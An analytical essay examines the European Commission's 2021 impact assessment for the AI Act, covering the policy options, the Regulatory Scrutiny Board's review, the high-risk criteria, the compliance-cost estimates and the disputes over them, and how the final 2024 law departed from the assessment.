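# The European Commission's 2021 Impact Assessment for the AI Act

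## What the document is and how its quality was reviewed

An impact assessment is a report that staff of the European Commission, the EU's executive, write before the Commission proposes a new law. They describe a problem, compare ways of dealing with it, and estimate what each would cost and achieve. The Commission drafts nearly all EU legislation, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, can amend the drafts and vote on them. Both receive the assessment with the proposal, so it is both a check on the Commission's reasoning and part of its case to the legislators.

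On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, a law on AI for all sectors of the economy, and published its impact assessment, SWD(2021) 84. The web page that released it, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment of the Regulation on Artificial intelligence* (2021), has three files. The main report, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), is about 90 pages long and covers the problems, objectives, options, expected effects and plans for monitoring. The annexes contain the consultation results, notes on method, a list of high-risk uses with the reasons for including them, and a table of replies to the internal reviewers. The third file is a three-page summary, the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021).

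The Commission's department for digital policy led the writing, and a group from more than twenty departments discussed the drafts. The cost data came from a separate report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu produced it under a Commission contract, with co-authors at the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

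The staff compared five options and preferred Option 3+, a single law with binding duties for high-risk AI systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine, or if its use appears on a list. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market. Some fall on the user, the company or public body that uses the system (called the "deployer" in the final law). Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check by the provider or an outside body that it meets the legal requirements. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, the system is presumed to meet those requirements.

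### From expert guidelines to a proposal

In June 2018 the Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. In April 2019 the group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* set out seven requirements, among them human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. More than 350 organisations then tested a checklist based on them. The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported from their feedback that existing law already reflected some of the requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

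The Commission held a public consultation on the White Paper, a policy document that proposes ideas for legislation, from 19 February to 14 June 2020. It received more than 1,215 contributions (the main report also gives the figure as 1,250). In July the Commission published a short outline of the planned assessment, which received about 130 more comments.

The decision to legislate was well advanced by the time staff sent their first full draft for review in November 2020. The Commission's revised work programme for 2020 had already described the follow-up to the White Paper as legislative and named the treaty article it would rest on. In October, the Parliament asked for a law, and the heads of government asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The impact assessment is therefore more useful as an account of why the Commission chose this particular form of law than as an open inquiry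 into whether the EU should act.

### Six problems, four objectives and a baseline

The staff began with five characteristics of AI systems: opacity, complexity, continuous adaptation, autonomous behaviour and dependence on data. A given system may have only some of them. From these characteristics the European Commission derived six problems:

1. Safety risks. A medical imaging tool may misdiagnose patients whom its training data represented poorly, and a few stickers may make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed sign. EU safety law left out most stand-alone software, and its checks before sale assumed that a product stays the same afterwards.
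2. Risks to fundamental rights. AI can discriminate, manipulate people, or make mass surveillance cheap. Those it affects often do not know that a system played any part in the decision, which makes a complaint very difficult.
3. Weak enforcement. No rule obliged providers and users to keep the records an authority would need to reconstruct a decision. Existing rights law also fell mainly on the user, although the provider may be better placed to prevent the harm.
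4. Legal uncertainty. Companies could not tell who in the supply chain had to ensure what. In a 2020 Ipsos survey of 9,640 companies in 30 European countries, 69% of companies in the EU named a need for new laws or regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI.
5. Mistrust. Wary customers would buy less AI, and companies would then invest less in it. In a consumer survey in nine member states, about 56% of respondents had low trust in the authorities' ability to control AI.
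6. National fragmentation. Member states would write their own rules, and small companies would struggle most to sell across borders.

According to the staff, safety risks, rights risks and weak enforcement cause uncertainty, mistrust and fragmentation. The business surveys only loosely support this causal link. A company that reports a need for new laws may want regulation, or may be waiting to see what regulation brings. The staff also cited a German survey of 500 companies in which 87% favoured a risk-based approach to regulation, and added in a footnote that 54% thought regulating AI inhibits innovation.

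The EU's power to pass the law depended on one of the six problems, fragmentation. The main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works. Most of the staff's examples of fragmentation were voluntary schemes or plans. Denmark had launched the prototype of a data ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary certification system, and a German commission had recommended regulation in five tiers of risk. Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were among the countries considering whether they needed binding rules. Article 114 allows the EU to act before obstacles arise, so the staff did not have to show that the market was already fragmented, but their case was a forecast and should be judged as one.

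The general objective, which follows from the legal basis, is a single market that works properly, with conditions for trustworthy AI. The staff set four specific objectives under it. AI systems on the market should be safe and respect existing law on fundamental rights. Companies should have enough legal certainty to invest. Authorities should have the powers and resources to enforce the rules. A single market for lawful and safe AI should develop without fragmenting.

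The staff measured every option against a baseline, which was what they expected to happen without the new law. Data-protection and equality law would still apply, the EU would keep revising its laws on machinery and general product safety, the proposed Digital Services Act would cover online platforms, and industry would write more codes of ethics. Even so, the staff expected rights violations and exposure to safety risks to grow as AI spread.

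For its economic analysis, the Impact Assessment used market forecasts that put the EU's AI market in 2025 at between €32 billion and €66 billion, but argued that these might be too optimistic because they ignored the chance of a public backlash. Its main example was facial recognition. In March 2020 a forecaster predicted growth of 14.5% a year to 2027. That June, after claims that such systems discriminate, IBM left the business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. This shows that a backlash can happen, but it is little evidence of how likely one was in other uses of AI. The Impact Assessment also did not estimate how large the losses from a backlash would be.

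### The evidence of harm

Commission staff conceded that it "remains difficult to quantify the real magnitude of the risks to fundamental rights". They relied instead on case studies by research and campaign groups (chiefly AlgorithmWatch with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and the digital-rights network EDRi), court and tribunal decisions, and opinion surveys.

A Finnish tribunal barred a credit company from using certain statistical methods to score applicants. A court in The Hague found that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was opaque and interfered unduly with private life. The British Home Office dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applicants after allegations that it discriminated by nationality. Also in Britain, a speech-recognition system meant to catch cheating in English exams reportedly led to the wrongful deportation of up to 7,000 people.

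These cases show that the harms were real and had reached several areas of public and commercial life. They do not show how common the harms were, because campaigners and courts see only the cases that come to light. They can also be used to argue both for and against a new law, since existing law stopped the practice in Finland and the Netherlands. The staff answered that such remedies come after the damage, and that people who do not know an algorithm was involved will never bring a case. That argument is reasonable, but it also means that the number of undetected cases was unknown, and the need for checks before sale largely depends on that number.

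The consultation figures are less useful here because they measure how worried respondents were, not how often AI injures people or treats them unfairly. Of all respondents, 83% called the danger to safety an important or very important concern, and 89% said the same about discrimination. Anyone could respond, so the sample represents only those who chose to. Citizens made up 35% of respondents, and small and medium-sized companies about 7%.

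### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board is the Commission's internal body for reviewing draft impact assessments. In its report on 2020, the Board described its quality control as taking place between the impact assessment and the legislation, early enough to force changes. The European Parliament conducts its own review later. Its research service's digest *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists Hubert Dalli's initial appraisal of the assessment's strengths and weaknesses, from July 2021, three months after the Commission published the text.

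The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's verdicts. Commission staff submitted their draft on 18 November 2020, and the Board met on 16 December. Its opinion was negative and identified three significant shortcomings. The draft did not explain clearly how the law would fit with the Commission's other plans, above all new rules on liability for damage. It did not specify what each option contained, link the options to the problems or explain why the staff had discarded alternatives. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the AI systems the law would cover, or whether fixed costs might shut small companies out of the market.

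In its detailed comments, the Board wrote that the staff had dealt mainly with the legal form of the options and too little with their content. It wanted a firm justification for the four prohibited practices, the list of high-risk systems and the list of obligations. It asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, keep changing and behave unpredictably. It also asked how a list that changes over time could give companies legal certainty, and raised the possibility that developers would build some high-risk applications outside Europe. Finally, it requested a more balanced account of the consultation, including minority views, and a statement of what success would look like.

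In reply, the staff rewrote much of the document. They separated the AI law, which is meant to prevent harm, from the liability rules for compensating victims. They described what each option contained and added a table of rejected alternatives, including a complete ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). They left requirements on social and environmental well-being, which the Parliament had wanted, to voluntary codes.

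For the high-risk list, the Commission described a method based on the severity and likelihood of harm, and applied it to a pool of candidates that included 132 use cases from the International Organization for Standardization. It rejected letting each provider assess the risk of its own system. The method was a large improvement because legislators could now see the reasons for each entry and dispute them. The Commission's answer to the Board's question about unpredictable systems was weaker, because the method relies on the likelihood of harm, which is hard to estimate for such systems.

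The published version describes ideal success as European AI that violates no rights and physically harms nobody. It also lists provisional indicators of success, such as the number of serious incidents and the share of companies using AI, but sets no target values for them.

The Commission's staff reworked the section on costs to separate one-off from running costs and to identify what companies would do even without the law. They resubmitted the draft on 22 or 23 February 2021 (the Commission's own papers differ by a day). The Board's second opinion, dated 22 March in its published version, was positive and noted "substantial changes and significant improvements". The Board still objected that the staff had neither clearly justified their cost levels nor given the sources, and that the remaining uncertainty made it difficult to judge whether fixed costs could keep small companies and new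 entrants out of the market. It asked the staff to explain their method and to discuss in detail where and why their figures differed from those in the support study.

The Board also attached the draft's tables of costs and benefits to its opinion. The cost table gives amounts in euros for each AI application. The benefits table lists fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights and more beneficial applications as "not quantifiable", and trust, legal certainty and wider use of AI as "not directly quantifiable". Without figures for the benefits, the staff could not show by calculation that they would exceed the law's costs, and had to argue for the law in other ways. The Board told the department to deal with the remaining objection before consulting the rest of the Commission, and did not ask to see the text again.

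## How the five options were compared, and what the final law changed

Because the Commission's staff could not express the law's benefits in euros, they compared the options in words. For each option they judged how far it would improve on the baseline and whether its costs were justified. After the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for fuller descriptions, the European Commission set out what each option would contain:

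- Option 1 was a voluntary label. A provider could earn an EU "Trustworthy AI" label by meeting five requirements: good data governance, documentation, clear information about the system, human oversight, and accuracy and security. National authorities would monitor the label and could suspend it. Users of labelled systems would have no duties.
- Option 2 was a set of separate laws. The EU would amend existing rules on products such as machinery and toys, and pass new ones for specific problems such as recruitment software or deepfakes. Each law could define AI differently, and the authorities would have no common forum.
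- Option 3 was a single law for all sectors. It would ban a few practices, such as general social scoring by public authorities, and make the five requirements binding for high-risk systems. People would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes would need a label. All other AI would face no new duties.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for AI that is not high-risk. Industry associations would write the codes without Commission approval. A company that falsely claimed to follow one would commit an unfair commercial practice.
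- Option 4 applied the duties of Option 3 to every AI system, whatever its risk.

Nearly all of the options share the same five core requirements. The Commission therefore tested which systems the requirements should apply to and whether they should be mandatory. It did not test whether a shorter or longer list would work better.

### How the staff picked high-risk uses

A safety component of a product counted as high-risk if EU law already required an outside body to check that product before sale, as it does for some lifts and medical devices. Cars and aircraft have their own approval systems, so the new requirements would only guide later changes to the rules for those sectors.

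For all other AI, the staff assessed each use against ten criteria:

1. how widely the system is used, or soon will be
2. whether it has already caused harm or serious concern
3. how severe the harm would be
4. how many people it could affect
5. whether it could cause more than one kind of harm
6. how much people depend on the outcome, and whether they can opt out
7. how vulnerable they are in relation to the user
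8. how easily someone could reverse the outcome
9. what legal remedies exist
10. how far existing EU law already prevents the harm

Recruitment software raises concerns under several of these criteria. Job applicants can rarely opt out, they have less power than the employer, and one product may screen people for many employers.

Besides the International Organization for Standardization's use cases, the staff considered candidates from the Parliament, the consultation and other research. The resulting list included recruitment, access to education, eligibility for social benefits, credit scoring, remote biometric identification, and several uses in policing, courts and border control. The staff left out some of the Parliament's suggestions. They argued that algorithmic trading already had detailed rules, and they expected other pending laws to cover election campaigns. They found that existing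 law was sufficient for brokering and taxation, and that there was too little evidence of harm in those areas.

The Impact Assessment dropped the White Paper's idea of naming high-risk sectors first, because a sensitive sector can include harmless uses, such as document management in the justice system.

The main report gives no weights for the ten criteria and no threshold at which a use becomes high-risk, so two careful assessors could classify the same system differently. The limited evidence of harm matters most for the second criterion, because a use that nobody monitors will have little recorded harm. The Commission could partly remedy this by adding uses later through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without a full legislative procedure.

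### The scores and what decided them

The staff graded each option on the four specific objectives and then judged its efficiency, coherence and proportionality. Their written verdicts were as follows.

| Criterion | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 3+ | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | No better than baseline | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
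| Legal certainty | No better than baseline | Partly better | Better | Better | Better |
| Governance and enforcement | No better than baseline | Partly better | Better | Better | Much better |
| Single market | Partly better | Partly better | Better | Much better | Better |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coherent with EU policy | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

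On effectiveness, Option 4 scored higher than Option 3+ on two of the four objectives, tied on legal certainty and scored lower on the single market. The staff rejected it because of its cost, which they estimated at about €3 billion in 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for the binding part of Option 3+. They thought most of the additional systems it would cover, such as industrial software, did not depend on public trust, so the extra spending would achieve little.

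Cost also explains Option 4's lower single-market score, because the staff expected fewer products to be on sale if AI became more expensive. Cost therefore counted against the option under three criteria.

The choice between Option 3+ and Option 4 did not depend on an accurate cost per system, because both options used the same figure and an error would raise or lower both totals together. The gap between them came from the staff's estimate that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which means Option 4 would cover roughly seven to twenty times as many systems. If the true share were much larger, the advantage of Option 3+ would shrink. The choice also depended on the extra benefits of Option 4 being small, which the staff argued but did not measure.

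Option 3+ scored higher than Option 3 only on the single market, because the staff expected voluntary codes to increase trust. They admitted not knowing how many companies would adopt the codes. The staff had counted similar uncertainty heavily against Option 1, giving it no credit on safety because providers of risky systems might never apply for the label. The difference is partly justified, since binding duties would already cover the riskiest systems under Option 3+. Even so, the grade of "much better" was generous given the unknown take-up.

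The staff called the costs of Option 2 impossible to estimate but still judged it cost-effective, on the assumption that legislators would act only where the benefits justified it. They conceded that, for the uses they covered, tailored rules would probably limit risks better than a general law. But they objected that many uses would stay uncovered, that legislation would come late, and that one system could fall under several inconsistent laws.

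Some of those faults came from how the staff had defined the option. Sectoral laws with a shared definition of AI and a common forum for regulators would have avoided part of the inconsistency, but the five options did not include such a version. One comment from national governments in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) concerned whether the Commission had sufficiently proved that sectoral regulation could not achieve the aim. In 2026 the EU moved one product group, machinery, to "a sectoral approach" because of possible overlaps, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

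### What the consultation can show

In the 2020 consultation, 42.5% of respondents supported limiting new requirements to high-risk AI, while 30.6% doubted this approach. Small and medium-sized companies favoured the limit by 51% to 21%, and a clear majority of large companies also supported it. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it.

The overall percentage depends heavily on who chose to reply. More replies from companies would have raised it and more from campaign groups would have lowered it, and it was not a majority even of those who answered. The differences between groups are more informative, although each group was self-selected too. Companies, which would have to pay for compliance, mostly wanted narrow duties, while organisations that speak for affected people tended to want wider ones. Respondents were also commenting on the White Paper and could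 not choose between Options 3+ and 4.

On enforcement, 62% of respondents wanted checks both before and after a system reaches the market, and the staff chose this combination. They found it harder to decide who should do the first check. The European Commission wrote that independent bodies would protect fundamental rights more effectively than a provider's internal checks. It nevertheless proposed internal checks for almost all the listed uses, and outside assessment only for remote biometric identification in public places, because the sector was changing fast and few people yet knew how to audit AI.

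The staff preferred codes of conduct to a voluntary label for lower-risk AI, although 50.5% of consultation respondents found a label useful and the Council and the Parliament had both called for one. The staff reasoned that a label could be too costly for small companies and might be confused with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

### The debate over a risk-based law

The main argument for the approach is that it directs companies' money and regulators' time to the systems most likely to cause serious harm. A small company with a harmless product has almost no obligations. A single law also helps providers that sell to several sectors, since they can reuse the same procedures.

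The staff recognised a weakness in this approach. Risk rises gradually, but the law sets a single threshold, and systems just below it avoid nearly all the duties. The staff hoped that voluntary codes would help with these borderline cases. They also accepted that providers might move investment towards uses the law does not cover, where innovation would be cheaper.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised a related objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), warning that full harmonisation could prevent member states from pursuing legitimate AI policies of their own. The Commission saw the same effect as an advantage, because it would protect low-risk systems from 27 sets of rules. But if the high-risk list omits a dangerous use, the EU imposes no high-risk duties on it, and a national parliament may be unable to fill the gap. How long the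 gap lasts then depends largely on how quickly the Commission updates the list.

Martin Ebers supported risk-based regulation in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) but argued that important parts of the final Act do not follow it. The ten criteria of 2021 partly support his criticism, because they all concern harm or protection from harm, and none measures what people would lose if a useful system became more expensive or never reached the market.

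### Rejected ideas that returned

The Council and the Parliament agreed on the law in December 2023, and it was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, according to European Sources Online. The final law included limited versions of three ideas that the staff had discarded.

The first was the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which an organisation examines, before using a system, how it could affect people's rights. The Council of Europe and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had recommended such assessments. The staff thought them unnecessary because users would normally have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway. Campaigners disagreed, and ECNL (2022), a civil society organisation, proposed a detailed assessment for all users of high-risk AI and a basic checklist for other providers and users.

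Article 27 of the final law is much narrower. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) called it a "light version" that was relatively easy to comply with. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in banking and insurance. Those covered have to assess only what other legal duties, such as the data protection assessment, do not already cover. The legislators thus rejected the staff's view that existing law was enough, but shared the staff's concern about duplication.

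Predictive policing followed a similar course. More than 60 non-governmental organisations had asked for bans on several uses of AI by public authorities. The staff replied that the high-risk requirements would make such systems safe enough, and that a ban would also rule out beneficial uses. Article 5 now prohibits systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. The bans the organisations wanted on AI in welfare allocation and border control did not become law, and neither did a complete ban on remote biometric identification. According to the Council of the EU, the law bans police from using it in real time in public places, with defined exceptions.

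The third idea was to let providers judge the risk of their own systems. In 2021 the staff had rejected this because companies would face uncertainty and extra cost in working out whether the law applied to them. The final law keeps the Commission's list but lets a provider conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk. Under Article 6, reproduced in *Classification Rules for High-risk AI Systems*, this is possible if the system:

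- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed,
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or
- prepares for an assessment that falls within a listed use.

Recital 53 gives file handling and translating initial documents as examples of preparatory tasks. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

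The staff thought the rejected self-assessment proposal had an advantage, because it could catch dangerous uses missing from the list. The final rule lacks this advantage, since it can only exempt listed systems, not add unlisted ones. It spares providers of trivial tools a good deal of work, but it also brings back some of the uncertainty that the staff wanted to avoid.

### Why general-purpose models did not fit

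A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it. None of the five options had separate duties for such models. Under the preferred option, providers would have every high-risk system certified for a "specific intended purpose", so that its performance in that use could be verified. The purpose determined whether the system was high-risk, what data suited it and how accurate it had to be.

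If a company adapted a language model to rank job applicants and substantially changed the model's purpose, it would take on the provider's duties under the 2021 plan. It might not have access to the training data or technical records needed to fulfil them, while the original developer, who had both, might have no high-risk duties. Option 4 covered all AI but used the same requirements, so its wider scope alone would not have solved this problem.

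The Council and the Parliament added rules for general-purpose AI models during their negotiations. They were still exploring compromises in autumn 2023 and agreed on the rules in the final round, from 6 to 8 December. According to the Council of the EU, developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the models the information they need to comply. Developers must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content.

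Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluating the models, reducing risks, maintaining cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. These models could not be identified by their intended purpose, so the negotiators used a measure of scale, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. They set the initial threshold at 10^25, above the Parliament's first proposal and below the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. The Commission can also designate individual models, and it must adjust the threshold as technology changes. The 2021 assessment did not compare alternatives for these duties or estimate their cost.

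## How the compliance costs were calculated and disputed

The Commission used the Standard Cost Model to estimate the costs of the duties it proposed in 2021. Under this method, analysts list the tasks a law creates, estimate how many hours each one takes, and multiply the hours by a wage. The method can be used before a law exists because analysts estimate the hours instead of taking them from the records of companies that have already complied.

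Devenyi and colleagues made those estimates in the support study. The European Commission used them selectively and arrived at much lower totals.

### From hours of work to €29,277 per system

Devenyi and colleagues started from tables the German government uses for the standard times of activities such as checking data or holding a meeting. For the data requirement, they identified nine tasks, from assessing the quality of a dataset to testing the system, and estimated that these take about 5,180 minutes, which costs €2,763 at €32 an hour. For some requirements, they added part of an employee's salary, or purchases such as €5,000 of security testing.

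| Requirement | Hours | Cost of hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 | Set aside as normal practice |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 | Set aside as a user's cost |
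| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 | |

The total compliance cost per system is 17% of €170,000, the figure Devenyi and colleagues used as the cost of developing a typical AI system. To estimate the cost for the whole economy, they divided the forecast value of the EU's AI market by €170,000 and multiplied the result by the compliance cost per system.

The €170,000 figure came from the web pages of companies that sell AI development, which quoted $100,000 to $300,000 for a custom system. The study treated the exact value as secondary, because a system that cost €340,000 would count as two units. That holds if compliance work grows in proportion to the development budget, but some of it surely does not. An employee needs about as long to learn the rules for a €50,000 system as for a €500,000 one, so developers of cheap systems would probably pay more than 17%.

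The wage matters more because everything the Commission counted in the table is paid working time, so doubling the wage would double its estimate. The €32 is Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought it too low for AI specialists, but the authors kept it because those experts worked in richer member states. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) later made the same complaint about using a single wage.

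### How the Commission reached €100 million to €500 million

The Commission's calculation had five steps:

1. It set aside robustness, because companies have to make sure their products work anyway, and human oversight, because the user pays for it. That left €10,780 per system.
2. It cut this by about a third, to between €6,000 and €7,000, for work that companies would do without the law and for what they would learn by 2025.
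3. It expressed the result as 4–5% of €170,000.
4. It applied that percentage to a market of €65 billion, which gave about €3 billion if the law covered all AI.
5. It assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, which gave €100 million to €500 million in 2025.

The percentage is slightly wrong, since €6,000 to €7,000 is 3.5% to 4.1% of €170,000. Correcting it would lower the €3 billion to between €2.3 billion and €2.7 billion. The Commission rounded the final range so roughly that this difference hardly matters, and the quality of the inputs is more important.

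| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | €32 | Measured, but for a whole sector |
| Hours per requirement | 27 to 113 | Assumed, from German standard times and expert comments |
| Cost of a system | €170,000 | Assumed, from advertised prices |
| Reduction for existing practice and learning | About one third | Assumed, with some sector data |
| EU AI market in 2025 | €65 billion | Forecast |
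| High-risk share | 5% to 15% | Assumed, with no data cited |

The reduction of a third is the business-as-usual factor, the share of a cost that companies would bear even without the law. Devenyi and colleagues ranked 17 sectors by how intensively they use data, on the theory that data-heavy sectors are better prepared. They assumed that the best-prepared sector, IT, would save 50% of the cost and that the others would gradually catch up. The average saving was 9% without this catching up and 36% in 2025 with it. Most of the reduction therefore comes from expected learning, and both the 50% ceiling and the speed of learning are assumptions.

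The Commission also seems to have counted some existing practice twice. The study reduced the €29,277 cost of all five requirements by 36%, or €10,648, to account for existing practice. The Commission excluded robustness, which alone costs €10,733, slightly more than that entire reduction, and then cut the remaining cost by another third. Without that second cut, its final range would be roughly €200 million to €620 million.

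The Commission justified its estimate of the high-risk share only by reasoning that high-risk uses are based on "exceptional circumstances", and it acknowledged that legislators had not yet settled the list of these uses. Devenyi and colleagues assumed 10% and wrote that the true share was unknown. The total cost is proportional to this share, so a share of 30% would double the upper end to about €1 billion.

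The Commission deliberately used the higher of two market forecasts, €65 billion, to get a maximum estimate. Its research service, the Joint Research Centre (2021), estimated that the EU invested €7.9 billion to €9 billion in AI in 2019 and would reach €22.4 billion by 2025 if growth continued at a similar rate. The Joint Research Centre (2022) then found that growth had slowed in 2020. These figures include public spending and staff training, so they do not measure quite the same thing as the forecast, but they suggest that €65 billion was high. Applying the Commission's method to €22.4 billion gives compliance costs of about €45 million to €170 million. The forecast year also passed before the duties applied, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

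The Commission described its result as a maximum, arguing that companies with high-risk products already take more care than average. That is plausible, but high-risk systems probably also need more testing and documentation than the average system on which the estimated hours were based. The total also leaves out users' costs. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost each user that needs it €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If every high-risk system had just one such user, this would add about €100 million to €460 million a year, roughly as much as the providers' costs, but a recruitment tool may have hundreds of users.

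The support study's totals were higher than the staff's. With all five requirements and a 10% high-risk share, Devenyi and colleagues estimated costs of €347 million to €726 million for 2025. Adding outside checks raised the upper estimate to €1.45 billion. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked the staff to discuss such differences in detail. In the published cost section, the staff explained why they set aside two requirements but did not include the study's totals.

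In August 2021, Haataja and Bryson pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission had excluded some of the support study's cost categories. They concluded that readers must treat the impact assessment and the support study as separate sources, and they listed topics on which the Commission should say more. The paper examined costs for individual providers and users and left the economy-wide totals for later.

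### Outside checks and the small-firm test

The Commission estimated the cost of conformity assessment separately. It expected an outside body to spend one to two and a half days reviewing a system's documentation, at a cost of €3,000 to €7,500. Since only some high-risk systems would need such a check, the Commission put the total at about €100 million.

Devenyi and colleagues estimated that a full examination of one system would cost €16,800 to €23,000. The higher figure included the provider's own paperwork and about 49 hours of reviewing, testing and auditing by an outside body. But they reported that such bodies seldom examine software this way because they lack the expertise and fear liability for defects they miss. In practice, companies that make medical software usually have their quality management system audited and their documentation reviewed. The Commission's estimate of €3,000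 to €7,500 covers only the document review, which makes it reasonable for a company that already has an audited quality management system but far too low for one that has to build it.

The Commission also assessed the effect on small and medium-sized firms. It expected the vast majority to have no new duties because their AI would not be high-risk. It conceded that the others would find compliance harder than large companies do, because they have fewer products and customers to spread the cost over. Compliance and an outside check would together cost €9,000 to €14,500. That is 5–8% of the roughly €174,000 of value that an average small or medium-sized firm adds in a year, and 13–21% of the roughly €69,000 added by one with fewer than ten employees.

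Those averages cover all kinds of businesses. A typical firm with €174,000 of value added could hardly afford to develop a €170,000 system, so the small AI providers that the law affects are probably larger than average or have outside investors.

The Commission said that small firms would gain more than large ones from public trust, because few customers know them, and from uniform rules, because they have no legal department to deal with 27 different sets. They would also have access to free testing facilities and to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under the supervision of an authority. The Commission could not put a value on this support, but it concluded that the law would not create a barrier to entry. However, its own contractors, Devenyi and colleagues, wrote that the upfront cost of a quality management system might be too high for small firms and "could effectively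 impose an entry barrier".

### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation published a far higher estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, by its analyst Benjamin Mueller. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that the news site Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%, and estimated that the act would cost a small firm with one high-risk product up to €400,000, about 40% of its profits.

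The €31 billion matches figures in the support study. Its higher forecast puts EU spending on AI at about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply published in September by the study's team at CEPS, infers the same derivation.

CEPS objected to Mueller's total mainly because he had applied the cost to all AI, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored what companies already do. The first objection is decisive. Applying the study's 10% share for high-risk systems and its reduction for existing practice gives a compliance cost of €1.0 billion to €2.4 billion over the same five years. Adding an outside check for every high-risk system raises the upper figure to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of Mueller's. His total also appears to include 2021 and 2022, when the law was still a draft.

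Mueller replied, correctly, that the 10% figure was arbitrary. He argued that the high-risk list affected sectors producing up to 35% of the European economy. But even if 35% of AI spending were high-risk, the five-year cost before any reduction would be about €11 billion, not €31 billion. CEPS and the Commission both replied that the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not software that plans timetables. Sector shares can also understate how much AI is high-risk, because companies in every sector use recruitment software, which the law also covers.

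The objection about existing practice is weaker than CEPS made it sound, because the size of the reduction depends on an assumed ceiling. It also raised the question of whether the law was necessary. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that companies must make their systems robust and accurate anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller replied that, if so, the law was hardly needed. The official answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' goodwill. Both positions make sense if most companies take this care and a minority do not. In that case, the minority would pay up to the full €10,733 per system, which the Commission's total should have included.

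The predicted fall in investment has less support. If a company's AI budget stays the same, a 17% overhead reduces what it can spend on development by about 15%. Total investment would fall by almost 20% only if companies also cut their budgets, and the size of those cuts depends on how strongly they react to higher costs. ITIF itself listed deterred investment in start-ups among the costs that nobody could quantify. The prediction also conflicts with the €31 billion estimate, which assumes that investment grows as forecast.

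The headline figure is nevertheless still in use, as in The Parliament Magazine's article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites a 2025 study.

### The dispute over quality management systems

The draft law required every provider of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Devenyi and colleagues took their cost figures mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a medical-device firm with 100 employees. Six of the 11 survey respondents at their workshop found his numbers the most realistic.

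The Commission's support study estimated that a firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and certify one product. This includes €80,000 to €160,000 for the procedures and €62,550 for building and auditing a separate information security system, which was expected to become best practice. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly the salary of one full-time employee.

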